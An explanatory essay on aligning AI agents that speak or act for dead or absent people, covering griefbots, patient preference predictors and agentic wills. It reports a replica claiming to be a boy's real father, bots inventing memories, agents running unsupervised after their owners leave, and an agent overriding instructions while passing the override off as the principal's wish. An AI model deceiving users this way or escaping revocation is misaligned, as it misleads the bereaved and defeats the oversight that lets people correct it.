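# Aligning AI agents that act for a dead or absent person

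## Agents whose principal cannot supervise them

Some AI systems speak, advise or act on behalf of a person who can no longer correct them. In AI research, an agent's *principal* is the person it acts for. An *absent principal* is one who cannot supervise the agent because they have died, are incapacitated (for example, unconscious in a hospital) or are out of contact. Aligning an AI agent ordinarily means getting it to do what its principal wants. The aim is the same when the principal is absent, but the person best placed to judge the result cannot do so.

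A 29-year-old woman in China set up Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot, to talk as her late grandmother. She gave it warm memories, some regrets from her grandmother's youth, and details of her illnesses, but left out anything that would shame the family. She used old recordings to reproduce the voice. When she uploaded an old photograph, the chatbot described a windy day on which she had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She had no memory of this. Li and Lan (2026), who interviewed her and 25 other users for *Remember You*, report that she wondered whether she had forgotten the episode or the software had invented it, a question her grandmother could have answered.

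### Three families of agent

The grandmother bot is a *griefbot*, or deadbot, which is a chatbot or avatar that imitates a particular dead person. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) uses the name *generative ghost* for a more ambitious kind of AI agent that represents a dead person, produces new content and may also carry out tasks, such as earning money for the descendants. It calls the counterpart for a living person a *generative clone*, which might answer a busy professional's less important email in her own style. If she dies and nobody switches the clone off, it becomes a generative ghost.

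When a patient cannot decide about treatment, a *surrogate*, often a relative, decides instead. The usual standard is *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. A *patient preference predictor* is software that estimates that choice, and it needs no voice or face. It can use the preferences of people who resemble the patient or, in the personalised version (P4), the patient's own messages and records. A surrogate or doctor receives the estimate as advice and may then act on it irreversibly.

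Delegated agents manage someone's affairs and keep running when that person can no longer be reached. NHIMG's *Ghost agents expose a runtime governance gap in AI identity* describes a mundane version that already occurs in companies, where agents keep working after the employee who created them has left. The agent logs in with its own key or service account, so closing the employee's account does not stop it. Strictly, the principal here is the company, which still exists but has lost the one person who was supervising the agent.

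Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, consider a harder case, agents that run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single operator can shut down. Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, runs language-model agents that hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay for their computing and create successor agents. Such an agent freezes when its wallet is empty and resumes when anyone adds funds, whether or not its owner is alive. The infrastructure is real, but the paper is speculative design built around a fictional standard from 2035, so its account of what such agents do after their owners die is an argument rather than a finding. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, imagine people deliberately using this infrastructure through an *agentic will*, a set of signed instructions that tell an AI agent what to do after the signer dies.

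How many people use any of this is hard to say. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, searched mainly in English and found 93 relevant products with public pages. Of these, 29 were afterlife services for humans and 24 were static memorials; 17 were for pets, and the other 23 were persona platforms or tools for copying a voice or likeness. The founder of You, Only Virtual, one of the better-known firms, puts its users only in the thousands, according to the 2026 feature *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*

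However, counting only specialist firms misses a lot of use. Seventeen of Li and Lan's 26 interviewees had used Doubao, which was not designed for mourning. Price is not much of a barrier either. Spitale and Germani (2025) report in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* that basic moving avatars in China cost 20 yuan, about three dollars, though custom video avatars can cost thousands.

Surveys suggest that most people do not want an AI version of a dead loved one. CTV News' *AI ghosts are a tool of our age* reports that 75% of people polled by Willful, a Canadian estate-planning company, did not want their partner's memories and personality in a chatbot after death. Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one* reports that only 6% in Ontario said they would want to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one. Empathy, another company in the bereavement market, surveyed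 more than 6,000 bereaved adults and found that 56% were comfortable with AI doing practical tasks such as paperwork, and 23% with AI recreating a loved one's voice.

### How a replica is built

The builder starts by collecting records. The company You, Only Virtual takes conversations, text messages and voice notes, and has customers fill in long questionnaires on subjects ranging from their scariest memories to their favourite foods. A replica can also be built from much less. In Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), the writer recreated a dead father from only about a dozen emails and letters plus a 100-word description. Unlike the letters, which the father wrote, the description is his child's opinion of him. The choice of records also shapes the replica, even when every record is genuine, as when the Chinese granddaughter left out the family shame.

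A persona prompt is a block of instructions, given to a general language model before the conversation begins, that describes whom to imitate. The prompt alone is enough to produce a griefbot. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people fill in a short survey about a dead relative or friend, covering the relationship, personality and way of talking. An operator gave these descriptions to GPT-4 and lightly edited its replies before passing them on. The model made up whatever the descriptions didn't cover, based on what people of that sort tend to say. One participant was struck by a line the model had made up, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?", and wondered where it had come from.

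Many builders add retrieval, in which the software searches the stored records for passages relevant to each question. Fredbot, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil and his daughter Amy made from his father's papers, returned only exact quotations. According to Scientific American, the bot that the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda made from her dead friend Roman Mazurenko's messages started out the same way, and her team later added the ability to write new messages in his style. In a system that does both, the retrieved passages go into the prompt and the model writes a reply around them, so a single sentence can mix a true memory with invented details about it.

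*Source grounding* is the ability to trace an output to something the principal actually said, wrote or did, and it suffers when the principal cannot supervise the agent. Shi and DiFranzo see an obvious link to what the person supplied when a service preserves the person's own stories or infers a reply from a small set of messages, but not when it generates fluent speech with no visible source record. That seems generous for inferred replies, which can be traced to the messages but may assert things the messages don't contain.

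Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's own writing, which changes the model's internal weights. It picks up turns of phrase and sentence length well, but it stores facts poorly, because no one can trace what the model says back to a particular passage. The model is therefore left to make up the content of what it says in the person's style.

Voice cloning also pairs a person's real sound with sentences that aren't the person's own. Doug Adams, a Californian whose mother had a following on TikTok, used more than 100 of her videos to have her voice cloned with ElevenLabs software. He calls the clone spot on, down to her laugh. Cloning may be the most misleading step of all, because listeners are used to treating a familiar voice as proof of who is talking.

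Finally, the builder may grant tools and accounts. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of AI agents in a test environment, gives an idea of the usual setup: a human owner, a machine of the agent's own, an email account, persistent storage and system-level tools. Agents built on the open-source OpenClaw framework run on the user's own computer, where, as CIPPIC notes, they can execute commands, read and write files, and use stored credentials. This step copies nothing of the person's character, but it gives the agent the person's powers, so anything made up in the earlier steps can do more harm. A made-up promise to lend a nephew money, unlike a made-up scarf, could cost someone money.

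### Seven design dimensions

Morris and Brubaker sort the possible designs for generative ghosts along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | The choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | First-party or third-party | A man records his life story for his family; a company builds a Shakespeare chatbot |
| Deployment timeline | Before or after death | An email clone that stays on when its owner dies; a bot that friends build after a fatal accident |
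| Anthropomorphism | Reincarnation or representation | "I love tulips"; "Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip" |
| Multiplicity | One ghost or several | A single ghost for everyone; one for the spouse and another for colleagues |
| Cutoff date | Static or evolving | A dead child's ghost that remains a child; one that "ages" |
| Embodiment | Physical or virtual | A robot or mixed-reality avatar; a chat window |
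| Representee | Human or non-human | A grandmother; the family dog |

Anthropomorphism and cutoff date bear most directly on whether an agent stays true to its principal.

A *reincarnation* deals with people as if it were the dead person, and a *representation* presents itself as a depiction. The cues include pronouns, tense, the bot's name, and whether it may claim to be alive or to have a soul. These choices affect more than tone. "I would want you to sell the house" sounds like testimony, while "She told your brother that the house was too big for her" is a claim about evidence, which the brother can confirm or deny and which can be qualified with "probably". Third-person wording does not stop a model from making things up, however.

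The wording also doesn't reliably keep users at a distance. In several of Manning and colleagues' sessions, people began calling the bot "grandma" or "grandpa" immediately after it introduced itself as a narrator. Christian participants who drafted agentic wills on Hu and Long's website wrote strict clauses that allowed the agent to speak about them but never as them.

The cutoff date covers the ghost's character, the data about the dead person, and the ghost's information about the world, each of which can change separately. A static ghost is easier to compare with the record, but it must still extrapolate when asked about events after the death. An evolving ghost can take in new events, such as a grandchild's birth or an election, and Morris and Brubaker expect that it may in time diverge substantially from the person.

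After a cancer diagnosis, Jason Gowin, a comedian in Pennsylvania, made a replica of himself with the company You, Only Virtual. His ten-year-old son talks to "Robo-Dad" a few times a week, and because the model improves with use, these conversations help to shape it. When the boy first asked whether it was his real dad, it answered yes, and his parents had to forbid that claim. Gowin can now compare the replica with himself, but after his death it could keep adapting to his son without that check.

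Even if a persona is fixed, the language model it runs on may change. Project December, a service for simulating the dead, has used a number of language models since 2020.

### Why ordinary supervision fails

People ordinarily supervise an AI agent through feedback, correction, clarification and revocation. They react to what it does, and the agent or its developer learns from the reaction. They fix particular mistakes, answer its questions before it acts, and can withdraw its authority altogether.

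Hu and Fangting explain the dependence on a living principal with an idea from contract theory that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had applied to AI. Instructions to an agent are an incomplete contract because no text covers every contingency. A principal who is present fills the gaps by noticing when the agent goes astray and correcting it, and law and custom fill some of the rest. When the principal is gone, nobody notices or corrects the agent's drift, so its errors compound. Law and custom remain, but they were never meant to supply one particular person's wishes.

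How much fails depends on the kind of absence.

| | Death | Incapacity | Temporary absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Ends for good | Stops, or shrinks to signs such as distress that others must interpret | Arrives late |
| Correction | The principal can never make one | Possible after recovery, too late for irreversible treatment | Works on return, for whatever the owner can still undo |
| Clarification | Impossible | Impossible when the decision falls due | Possible if the decision can wait |
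| Revocation | Falls to whoever holds the keys or the legal authority | Usually falls to a surrogate | Stalls until contact returns, unless the owner set an expiry date |

Death is the simplest case because everything the principal supplied stops at once. Incapacity is more complicated because the patient still has interests, may resist or show pleasure, and may one day wake up and judge what others did. Temporary absence mostly causes delay, which is harmless for an agent that can wait but serious for one with an open trading position. An owner who has lost her keys is alive and knows exactly what she wants, but cannot make the agent accept her instruction. The agent may also be unable to tell these situations apart. Hu and Fangting point out that, on a blockchain, a dead owner's wallet looks the same as a sleeping owner's.

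Other people can and do correct an agent when its principal cannot. One of Li and Lan's interviewees corrected the bot of her father by telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She also admitted that she was gradually forgetting his sterner side, because she did not want her father to be like that. She can still correct the bot, but her corrections have begun to reflect her wishes as well as his character.

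### Fidelity and comfort

*Fidelity* is how closely an agent's words and decisions match what the principal said, wanted or would have chosen, as measured by a stated standard. It is distinct from comfort to the *interactant*, the living person who deals with the agent. Morris and Brubaker list the benefits to each party separately. The person represented may gain a way to be remembered or to advise descendants, while the bereaved may gain solace or closure.

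A replica can help its user without accurately representing the dead person. The Scientific American writer's replica of their father was at times impersonal or weird, but the conversations still left the writer with more empathy for him. Participants in Manning and colleagues' study judged their bots more by emotional fit than by factual accuracy, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a replica is accurate. An accurate replica can also hurt its user. Morris and Brubaker imagine a son who learns from a generative ghost that his father strongly preferred his sibling. This might be true, but he would be worse off for hearing it.

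People who speak for the dead can deliberately try to represent them faithfully. In 2025, an avatar of Chris Pelkey, who had been shot dead, read a statement at his killer's sentencing in Arizona. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the text because the family did not trust generative AI with the script. She told Scientific American that she wrote what her more forgiving brother would have said, not what she would say. Wales exercised substituted judgment, and software supplied only the face and voice.

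A company that tunes a griefbot on its users' ratings is optimizing for comfort, and the bot will be faithful to the dead person only to the extent that users want an accurate portrayal. Similarly, a family in a hospital may feel great relief when a predictor indicates that their father would have refused further treatment, but their relief isn't evidence that he would have.

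## What the agent should be faithful to

Suppose a woman leaves an AI agent in charge of her estate with the instruction "keep the house in the family". Ten years after her death, her only heirs, two grandchildren, are destitute. The roof is failing, and a buyer has offered enough for the house to clear their debts. People who agree that the agent should be faithful to the grandmother can still disagree about whether that means keeping the house or selling it.

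### Four standards and one house

| Standard | What the agent tries to find out | What it does with the house |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instructions | What she wrote | Keeps it |
| Substituted judgment | What she would choose today if she could | Sells, if the evidence suggests she would have put the grandchildren first |
| Best interests | What is best for her | Unclear, because she is dead |
| Values on reflection | What she would want if she knew the facts and had thought her values through | Probably sells, if the house mattered to her as a way of looking after the family |

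Literal obedience is useful because anyone can check it and people who sign instructions today know what they will get. But the agent still has to interpret the instruction, for example to decide whether selling to a cousin would keep the house in the family. In this case, literal obedience also leaves the grandchildren poor and owning a ruin, which presumably defeats the instruction's purpose.

Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, split substituted judgment into a counterfactual question about what the person would have decided in the present circumstances and a moral claim that the surrogate should decide the same way. The grandmother's agent would look through her records for evidence of what she would have decided. It should probably sell the place if she once sold her jewellery to pay a son's debts, but perhaps not if she went without heating for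 years to keep it.

In medicine, a patient's *best interests* are whatever would best promote their welfare and health and avoid harm. The patient's preferences still count. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) explains that getting what one prefers is often strong evidence of well-being and may even be part of it. If the grandmother were alive with dementia, her agent might sell the house to pay for her care, whatever she had written. Now that she is dead, nothing the agent does can make her healthier or happier, and the agent could easily start weighing the grandchildren's welfare in place of hers. That may be the decent thing to do, but it is a different aim from being faithful to her.

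Under the reflective standard, the agent corrects for the principal's mistakes. For example, she may have cared about the house because she wrongly believed her grandfather had built it. This standard handles such cases well, but it also leaves the most room for error. Most people would want their grandchildren fed and housed, so a language model with little information about this particular woman will tend to infer that she would too. It would infer the same about almost anyone, including someone who really did care more about the house.

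### Kafka's notes to Max Brod

When Franz Kafka died in 1924, his friend Max Brod found two undated, unsent notes among his papers. *The Betrayed(?) Wills of Kafka and Brod* (Cohen, 2015) reproduces both. One asked Brod to burn every diary, manuscript, letter and sketch unread, and to collect and burn any that other people held. The other, a pencil note that Brod thought was earlier, said that six works, including *Metamorphosis*, could stand and asked him to burn the rest. Brod kept the papers and published *The Trial*, *The Castle* and *Amerika* within three years, then a collected edition in 1935. According to the London Review of Books' *Who Owns Kafka?*, he then put most of what remained away in suitcases, perhaps respecting Kafka's wish not to have it published, though not his wish to have it destroyed.

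An executor who followed Kafka's instructions literally would have burned his papers. In his epilogue to *The Trial*, Brod gave several reasons for thinking that Kafka didn't really want this. Brod had told Kafka that he would refuse, and thought that Kafka would have appointed someone else if he had been serious. Kafka had also kept releasing new stories for publication. Brod believed the notes came from a period of self-hatred, and the last year of Kafka's life had been happier. Kafka had resisted nearly every earlier publication, but then enjoyed seeing the book in print. One of his worries had been that publishing would interfere with his future writing, and this no longer applied after his death.

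There is a strong case for Brod's disobedience as substituted judgment, but hardly any of the evidence for it is in Kafka's notes. Brod could disobey on Kafka's behalf because he had known him for 22 years. An agent that had only the notes would have had no good reason to disobey them.

Dora Diamant, who was with Kafka at the end, gave an account that fits badly with Brod's claim that Kafka's destructive mood had passed. She recalled that in his last months he wanted to burn everything he had written, to free himself from his "ghosts". Literary Hub's *Kafka's Last Wish, Brod's First Betrayal* quotes her as saying that she respected the wish and burned some of his papers in front of him. Her evidence is better than most because she was obeying a man who could have told her to stop.

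After giving his reasons, Brod said that he had based his decision on the quality of the unpublished work and on none of those reasons. The quality would have been enough, he said, even if he had had no objection to the validity of Kafka's wishes. His argument had shifted from what Kafka wanted to what readers were owed, and by his own account he would have published even against Kafka's settled will.

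An AI agent could do what Brod did but be less candid about it, giving a plausible story about its principal's deeper wishes when it had decided for some other reason. One way to catch this is to ask whether the agent would have acted differently if the evidence about the principal had pointed the other way, as Brod said he would not have.

The novelist Milan Kundera accused Brod of setting a pattern for disobeying dead friends, but admitted that he too would have published Kafka's novels. As Cohen reads him, Kundera, unlike Brod, would have called this a breach of faith. Cohen thinks Kundera is too hard on Brod and suggests that Kafka knowingly chose the executor most likely to ignore him. Cohen may be right about Kafka, but admitting the breach is a good rule for software. An agent that overrides an instruction for somebody else's benefit should record that it did so, and should not present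 the override as an interpretation of what the principal meant.

Cohen compares Kafka with Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he later begged for release. The sailors followed his earlier wish because the Sirens had caused the later one. Brod, too, had to choose between two states of mind in one man, but his choice was harder than the sailors' because nobody had told him in advance which wishes to disregard.

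### Which version of the person

Substituted judgment sounds like a single question, but it has several blanks in it. Write the answer as

choice = C(*t*, *I*, *S*)

where *S* is the situation, *t* is the date of the version of the person whose choice counts, and *I* is the information that version has. The situation is given: the heirs are broke, or the patient needs a ventilator. The standard does not supply *t* or *I*, and different values can give opposite answers.

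An agent's advice can depend on the date at which it takes the person's preferences. Hannah Jones, a seriously ill British girl, refused a heart transplant in a case widely covered in 2008. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad, because otherwise she wouldn't have been there. A predictor faithful to the girl who refused would have advised against surgery, while one faithful to the 18-year-old would have advised it. Her later approval doesn't settle which one to follow, because if doctors had followed her refusal, she might not have lived to regret it. Wilkinson and colleagues count self-reinforcing preferences of this kind among the main challenges in predicting what young patients will come to want.

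They also describe a *digital life model*, a proposed simulation of how someone's outlook might change over time. It would combine a model of the person's values with data on how similar people's views changed once they were in the situation they had imagined. This could help a living patient think ahead. For a dead principal, it is harder to say what the model would estimate. The grandmother died ten years ago, so a griefbot that goes on "ageing" in effect sets *t* to today, when there is no version of her to be right or wrong about.

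What the agent supposes the grandmother knows matters just as much. It will obviously suppose she knows that her grandchildren are destitute. Should it also suppose she knows that one of them gambled away his savings, or that the buyer plans to demolish the house? Each fact could change her answer, so whoever selects the facts has a good deal of control over the result, even if the model of her is perfect.

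The person's condition when she chooses also matters. The bioethicist Schwan asked the people who proposed P4, the personalised patient preference predictor, whether it should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits the patient's values. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the proposers favour the choice that best fits the patient's values. They give the example of a patient with a morbid fear of needles who would have refused an intravenous drug while conscious. They think doctors shouldn't withhold the drug for that reason once the patient has lost capacity.

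This concession moves P4 from substituted judgment, as Wilkinson and colleagues define it, to the reflective standard. It also allows doctors to give an unconscious patient something that the same patient could have refused when awake and competent. The needle case seems acceptable because an unconscious patient won't experience the fear. The grandmother's case is harder if she would have refused to sell out of pride. Pride might be an obstacle to acting on her values, like the fear of needles, or it might be one of those values. Her records are unlikely to show which, and treating pride as an obstacle in the model is a moral judgment about her.

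### How steady preferences are

The choice of date would hardly matter if people rarely changed their minds. Most of the evidence on how often they do comes from studies that ask patients about end-of-life care more than once.

Older evidence suggests that end-of-life preferences are fairly stable. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences to forgo a treatment were generally steadier than preferences to receive one, so a recorded refusal is somewhat better evidence of what the person would want than a recorded request. Still, a sizeable minority change their preferences, and it is hard to predict who will. Nine of the studies examined whether preferences changed with health, and the review found no consistent relationship.

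A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is much less reassuring. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of the studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. None of the nine studies that examined age or gender found a link with these changes. Other studies found links with low mood, recent hospital stays and misunderstandings about prognosis, but most of these links rested on one or two studies each, and their direction was often unclear.

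The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after any change at any point, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. By this definition, researchers who ask more often will catch more changes. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. If every repeat of the question carried an independent 10% chance of a new answer, a study with two rounds would find that 10% of patients had changed and a study with seven rounds would find 47%, even though the patients were equally steady in both.

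Murali and colleagues also found no relationship between the length of follow-up and the amount of change. If people's values were drifting steadily, longer studies should have found more change. The pattern looks more like fluctuation around a stable point, although 15 very different studies can't establish that. If values do fluctuate this way, the answer a patient gave on their last competent day deserves less weight than it usually gets, and an agent would do better to look at what the person said over a longer period.

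An agent could follow a person's deeper goals if these stayed stable while particular choices varied, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a cohort of frail older people rated the importance of six aims over 24 weeks. At least 80% of participants gave stable ratings for five of the aims, including comfort and independence. Only 61% did so for extending life, the aim that decisions about life support most often depend on. Murali and colleagues saw no difference in rates of change between broad goals and specific preferences. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found only four studies of general goals, while most tracked particular treatments.

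All of this concerns medical care. Wishes about a house may well be more stable than wishes about a ventilator, because people usually know what living in the house is like.

### Whether a predicted choice respects the patient

Some critics think that even if a predictor overcame all these difficulties and correctly predicted that a patient would have refused the ventilator, following it would still not respect her autonomy. The question comes up often in hospitals, where, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a quarter to a third of adult patients lack capacity when key decisions must be made.

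Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than giving her the right treatment. She has to make the decision herself, and an unconscious patient hasn't made one. If matching presumed values were enough, a doctor who secretly gave a competent patient a placebo, reasonably assuming she would prefer it, would be respecting her autonomy. Hardly anyone would accept that. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, make the related objection that respect requires engaging with the patient's own reasons, and that a language model doesn't understand reasons. They have since helped build a prototype predictor that uses other machine-learning methods.

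Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), who proposed P4, answered Annoni directly in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*. They agree that nobody can respect the current autonomy of someone who has none, but say a surrogate can respect the autonomy the patient used to have. They propose an order of evidence. A competent patient's present choice comes first, which rules out the secret placebo. If there is no such choice, the surrogate follows a specific advance directive. If there is no directive either, the surrogate follows the patient's more general values, which a predictor can help identify. They add that Annoni's standard is too strict, because if respect required explicit consent at the time, neither advance directives nor emergency treatment of unconscious people would respect autonomy.

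In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues argue that a family can do right by Grandpa if they know he would refuse treatment in a coma with poor prospects, even if they don't know why. A model can also produce reasons for people to check. It might cite an email in which John, after seeing a friend's father left unable to speak by a stroke, said he would never want to live like that. The family could then decide how much the email proves. Earp and colleagues also reject the demand for certainty, because no surrogate can offer it and existing surrogates often guess wrong.

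*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy" that account for much of this disagreement. Autonomy as *sovereignty* means weighing the options and deciding for oneself. Neither a predictor nor a relative acting as surrogate contributes to that. Autonomy as *authenticity* means having one's life go according to one's own values. An accurate predictor can help with that, though less so for patients whose values are unusual for people like them. Annoni is right about sovereignty, but the objection applies equally to relatives, so it doesn't show that predictors are worse.

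The disagreement still has practical consequences. Annoni would justify predictors by their ability to honour the patient's identity or to lighten the burden on surrogates. Lightening that burden helps the surrogates, but it isn't a way of being faithful to the patient.

The most promising answer to the autonomy objection may be to ask people beforehand whether they want a predictor used. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey of 1,169 people, of whom 78.9% would want a predictor to help if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2% would not. Using the predictor for someone who said yes carries out a decision she actually made, but using it for someone who said no would go against her wishes about how others should decide for her, even if the prediction were perfect.

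*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a personalised predictor could also estimate this, including how much weight the patient would give to her family's views against her own. That seems useful for weighing the family's views. It is much less convincing as permission to rely on the predictor, because that permission would come from the predictor's own output.

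Another option is to stop claiming to speak for the patient. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using predictors for best-interest decisions, which are common in intensive care. A prominent objection to predictors is that they rely on impersonal information, such as what other people of the patient's age and background prefer. Weissglass and colleagues argue that even if this objection rules out predictors for substituted judgment, predictors could still make best-interest decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster. They call this use a safe harbour in which developers could settle the open technical questions.

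The argument works because a best-interest decision isn't meant to be the patient's own, so statistics about similar people are ordinary evidence about what tends to be good for someone like her. Its safety depends on everyone remembering that the software estimated what would be good for the patient, not what she would have wanted. "Patients like your father usually do better without this" can easily become "your father wouldn't have wanted this" by the time it reaches the family. The proposal also requires a patient who has interests, which raises the problem of the grandmother's house again.

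### Whether the dead have interests

Philosophers disagree about whether events after a person's death can be bad for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) uses the term *posthumous harm thesis* for the claim that they can.

The argument against the dead having interests is that an interest must belong to somebody, and after death there is nobody left to have it. On this argument, no one can harm the dead. In a 1981 passage quoted in *The interests of the dead*, Partridge goes further and concludes that the living have no responsibilities to the dead either. On his view, anyone who disagrees must accept the absurd claim "We owe X to P, and there is no P".

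Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher replied that the victim is the person as they were when alive. Suppose the grandmother worked night shifts for twenty years to pay for a house that would stay in the family. If the agent sells it, it was true all along that she was working for something that would fail. The sale settles which description of her life is correct without changing the past, much as a child's later career can settle whether a teacher was right about him. Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her* recounts a parallel from Thomas Nagel, in which illness reduces a man to a contented, childlike state. Something terrible has happened despite his contentment, and the natural person to pity is the man he used to be.

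One could accept that the sale frustrates something the grandmother wanted but deny that it harms her. On this account, harm requires some change in the victim's own condition, and the sale changes nothing in hers. But then secret betrayals during life are harmless too, as long as the victim never finds out and nothing else in her life changes. Many people find that hard to believe, and whether such betrayals are harmful is probably the crux of the dispute. Someone who thinks that a deceived husband is worse off even if he dies happy already accepts that a life can go badly in ways its owner never experiences, and will need a further reason to deny that this can also happen after death. *Welfare and Harm After Death* defends the view that events can affect a person's welfare after the person has ceased to exist.

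If Feinberg and Pitcher are right, the best-interests standard does apply to the dead, which gives the agent a reason to take the grandmother's wishes seriously. But her surviving interests are in whatever she cared about, so the agent still has to work out how much she cared about the house and how much about the grandchildren, and the standard provides no extra evidence about that.

If Partridge is right, the agent has no interests of hers to weigh, and the grandchildren's need looks decisive. There may still be other reasons to follow her instruction, the most solid being that living people rely on agents following such instructions. Someone who signs an agentic will today gets peace of mind from expecting the agent to follow it, and a company that sold such agents while planning to drop the instructions at death would be cheating living customers. This supports keeping to instructions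 in general, but it is weaker in extreme cases. Few people would lose confidence in their own arrangements on learning that an agent had sold a collapsing house to rescue its owner's grandchildren, and many might be relieved.

Others appeal to respect. *Digital Replacement of the Dead* (Buben, 2025) discusses the philosopher Patrick Stokes's roughly Kantian view that we wrong the dead when we treat them merely as means to our own ends. Buben himself worries about people using a griefbot to fill the gap that someone left, as if the person had been a set of functions that something else could take over. These objections count against some ways of using a replica without assuming that the dead can lose welfare. But Partridge could ask who we are wronging, and Buben's observation that most people behave as though they have duties to the dead shows only that the belief is common. Respect also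 gives little guidance about the house, since an agent could either sell it or keep it respectfully.

None of this weakens an agent's obligations to a principal who is unconscious or out of contact. That person is still alive, has interests under any of these theories, and may recover or return and learn what the agent did.

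## Recording a person's values before they are gone

The agent in charge of the grandmother's house has to work out why she wanted to "keep the house in the family", which she could have explained in a minute while she was alive. How much it has to guess depends on what she recorded, and different ways of recording her values would have preserved different things about her.

| Method | What it might have recorded about the house |
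|---|---|
| Form | "Keep the house in the family" |
| Ratings of values | Family 6 out of 6, tradition 5, wealth 2 |
| Worked dilemmas | She would sell to pay for a grandchild's operation, but not to fund a grandchild's business |
| Long interview | The story of the night shifts that paid for it |
| Records left for other purposes | A receipt for the jewellery she sold to pay her son's debts |

### What each record keeps and loses

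An advance directive is a document in which a patient who can still make decisions states which treatments she would accept or refuse later, or who should decide for her. Signing one is itself a decision, a point *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* takes from Buchanan and Brock, who called directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Her signature authorises other people to act, whereas an email she wrote about a friend's stroke would only give them a clue to her wishes.

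Directives are often too vague for the decision at hand, and doctors can't always find them. Yes/no boxes also give people no way to say they are unsure, so a tentative choice looks the same as a firm one. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients with no clear preference at the start were the most likely to change later.

Rating scales measure how much someone cares about things in general. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) used a standard questionnaire with 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values. Participants marked each description from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". A value's score is the average of its three answers minus the person's average over all 57, so it shows what the person cares about more than other things, even if they mark everything high. But the scores don't show what the person would give up. If the grandmother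 scored high on both family and tradition, the agent would still not know whether to sell.

Yun and colleagues compared the questionnaire with several weeks of casual chat between each of 20 participants and a chatbot. A language model used either the chats or the questionnaire scores to answer questions as each participant, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Participants rated the answers from 0% (not like me at all) to 100%, without knowing which version had produced them. The chat version averaged 77%, the questionnaire version 73% and a depersonalised version 51%. With 20 people, the four-point gap between the first two means little. When participants compared charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire to the one a model had inferred from the chats, though people can be expected to recognise answers they gave themselves.

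Chats, emails and receipts show how a person behaves when nobody is asking about her values, and they take her no extra work to produce. But they cover only what happened to come up. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the chatbot's impression of her would be limited to her job. Another noticed that the model ranked technology and mathematics above subjects he had never discussed. An agent could similarly conclude that the grandmother cared little about a house she had no reason to mention in emails.

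An agent also needs to know which records are instructions. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to use a person's past answers as "behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". That is a sensible way to use an email, but an agent should follow a signed refusal of medical treatment as an instruction.

A worked dilemma makes someone choose in a specific case, forcing a trade-off that a rating scale avoids. A model can learn from these choices. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) questions the usual assumption that people will answer the same dilemma the same way twice. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), many participants who judged dilemmas about patients gave quite different weights to the same features in different sessions. The values behind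 their choices, such as putting equality before efficiency, may be steadier. Anyone who uses dilemmas to instruct an agent should repeat some of them and record how often the answers agree.

Long interviews let people explain themselves. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes two-hour AI interviews with 1,052 Americans. Using the interviews, a model reproduced people's survey answers 83% as consistently as the people themselves did, compared with 74% when it had only demographic details.

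Interviews seem to reveal much less about hard decisions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults for about an hour each, then gave them 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of their answers with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer scored 40.7%.

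Most of the errors came from missing information in the transcripts. A second model examined 453 of the errors and found that in 85% of them, nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. When it read the transcripts without seeing the answers, it found an explicit statement about the kind of situation in question in only 9 of 782 cases. The interviews did contain information about personality, since adding the follow-up questions raised the model's success at guessing people's personality types from 33% to 54%. But people had mostly described what they are like, which seldom settles what they would do. A stronger model wouldn't help much, because the transcripts usually lack the necessary evidence.

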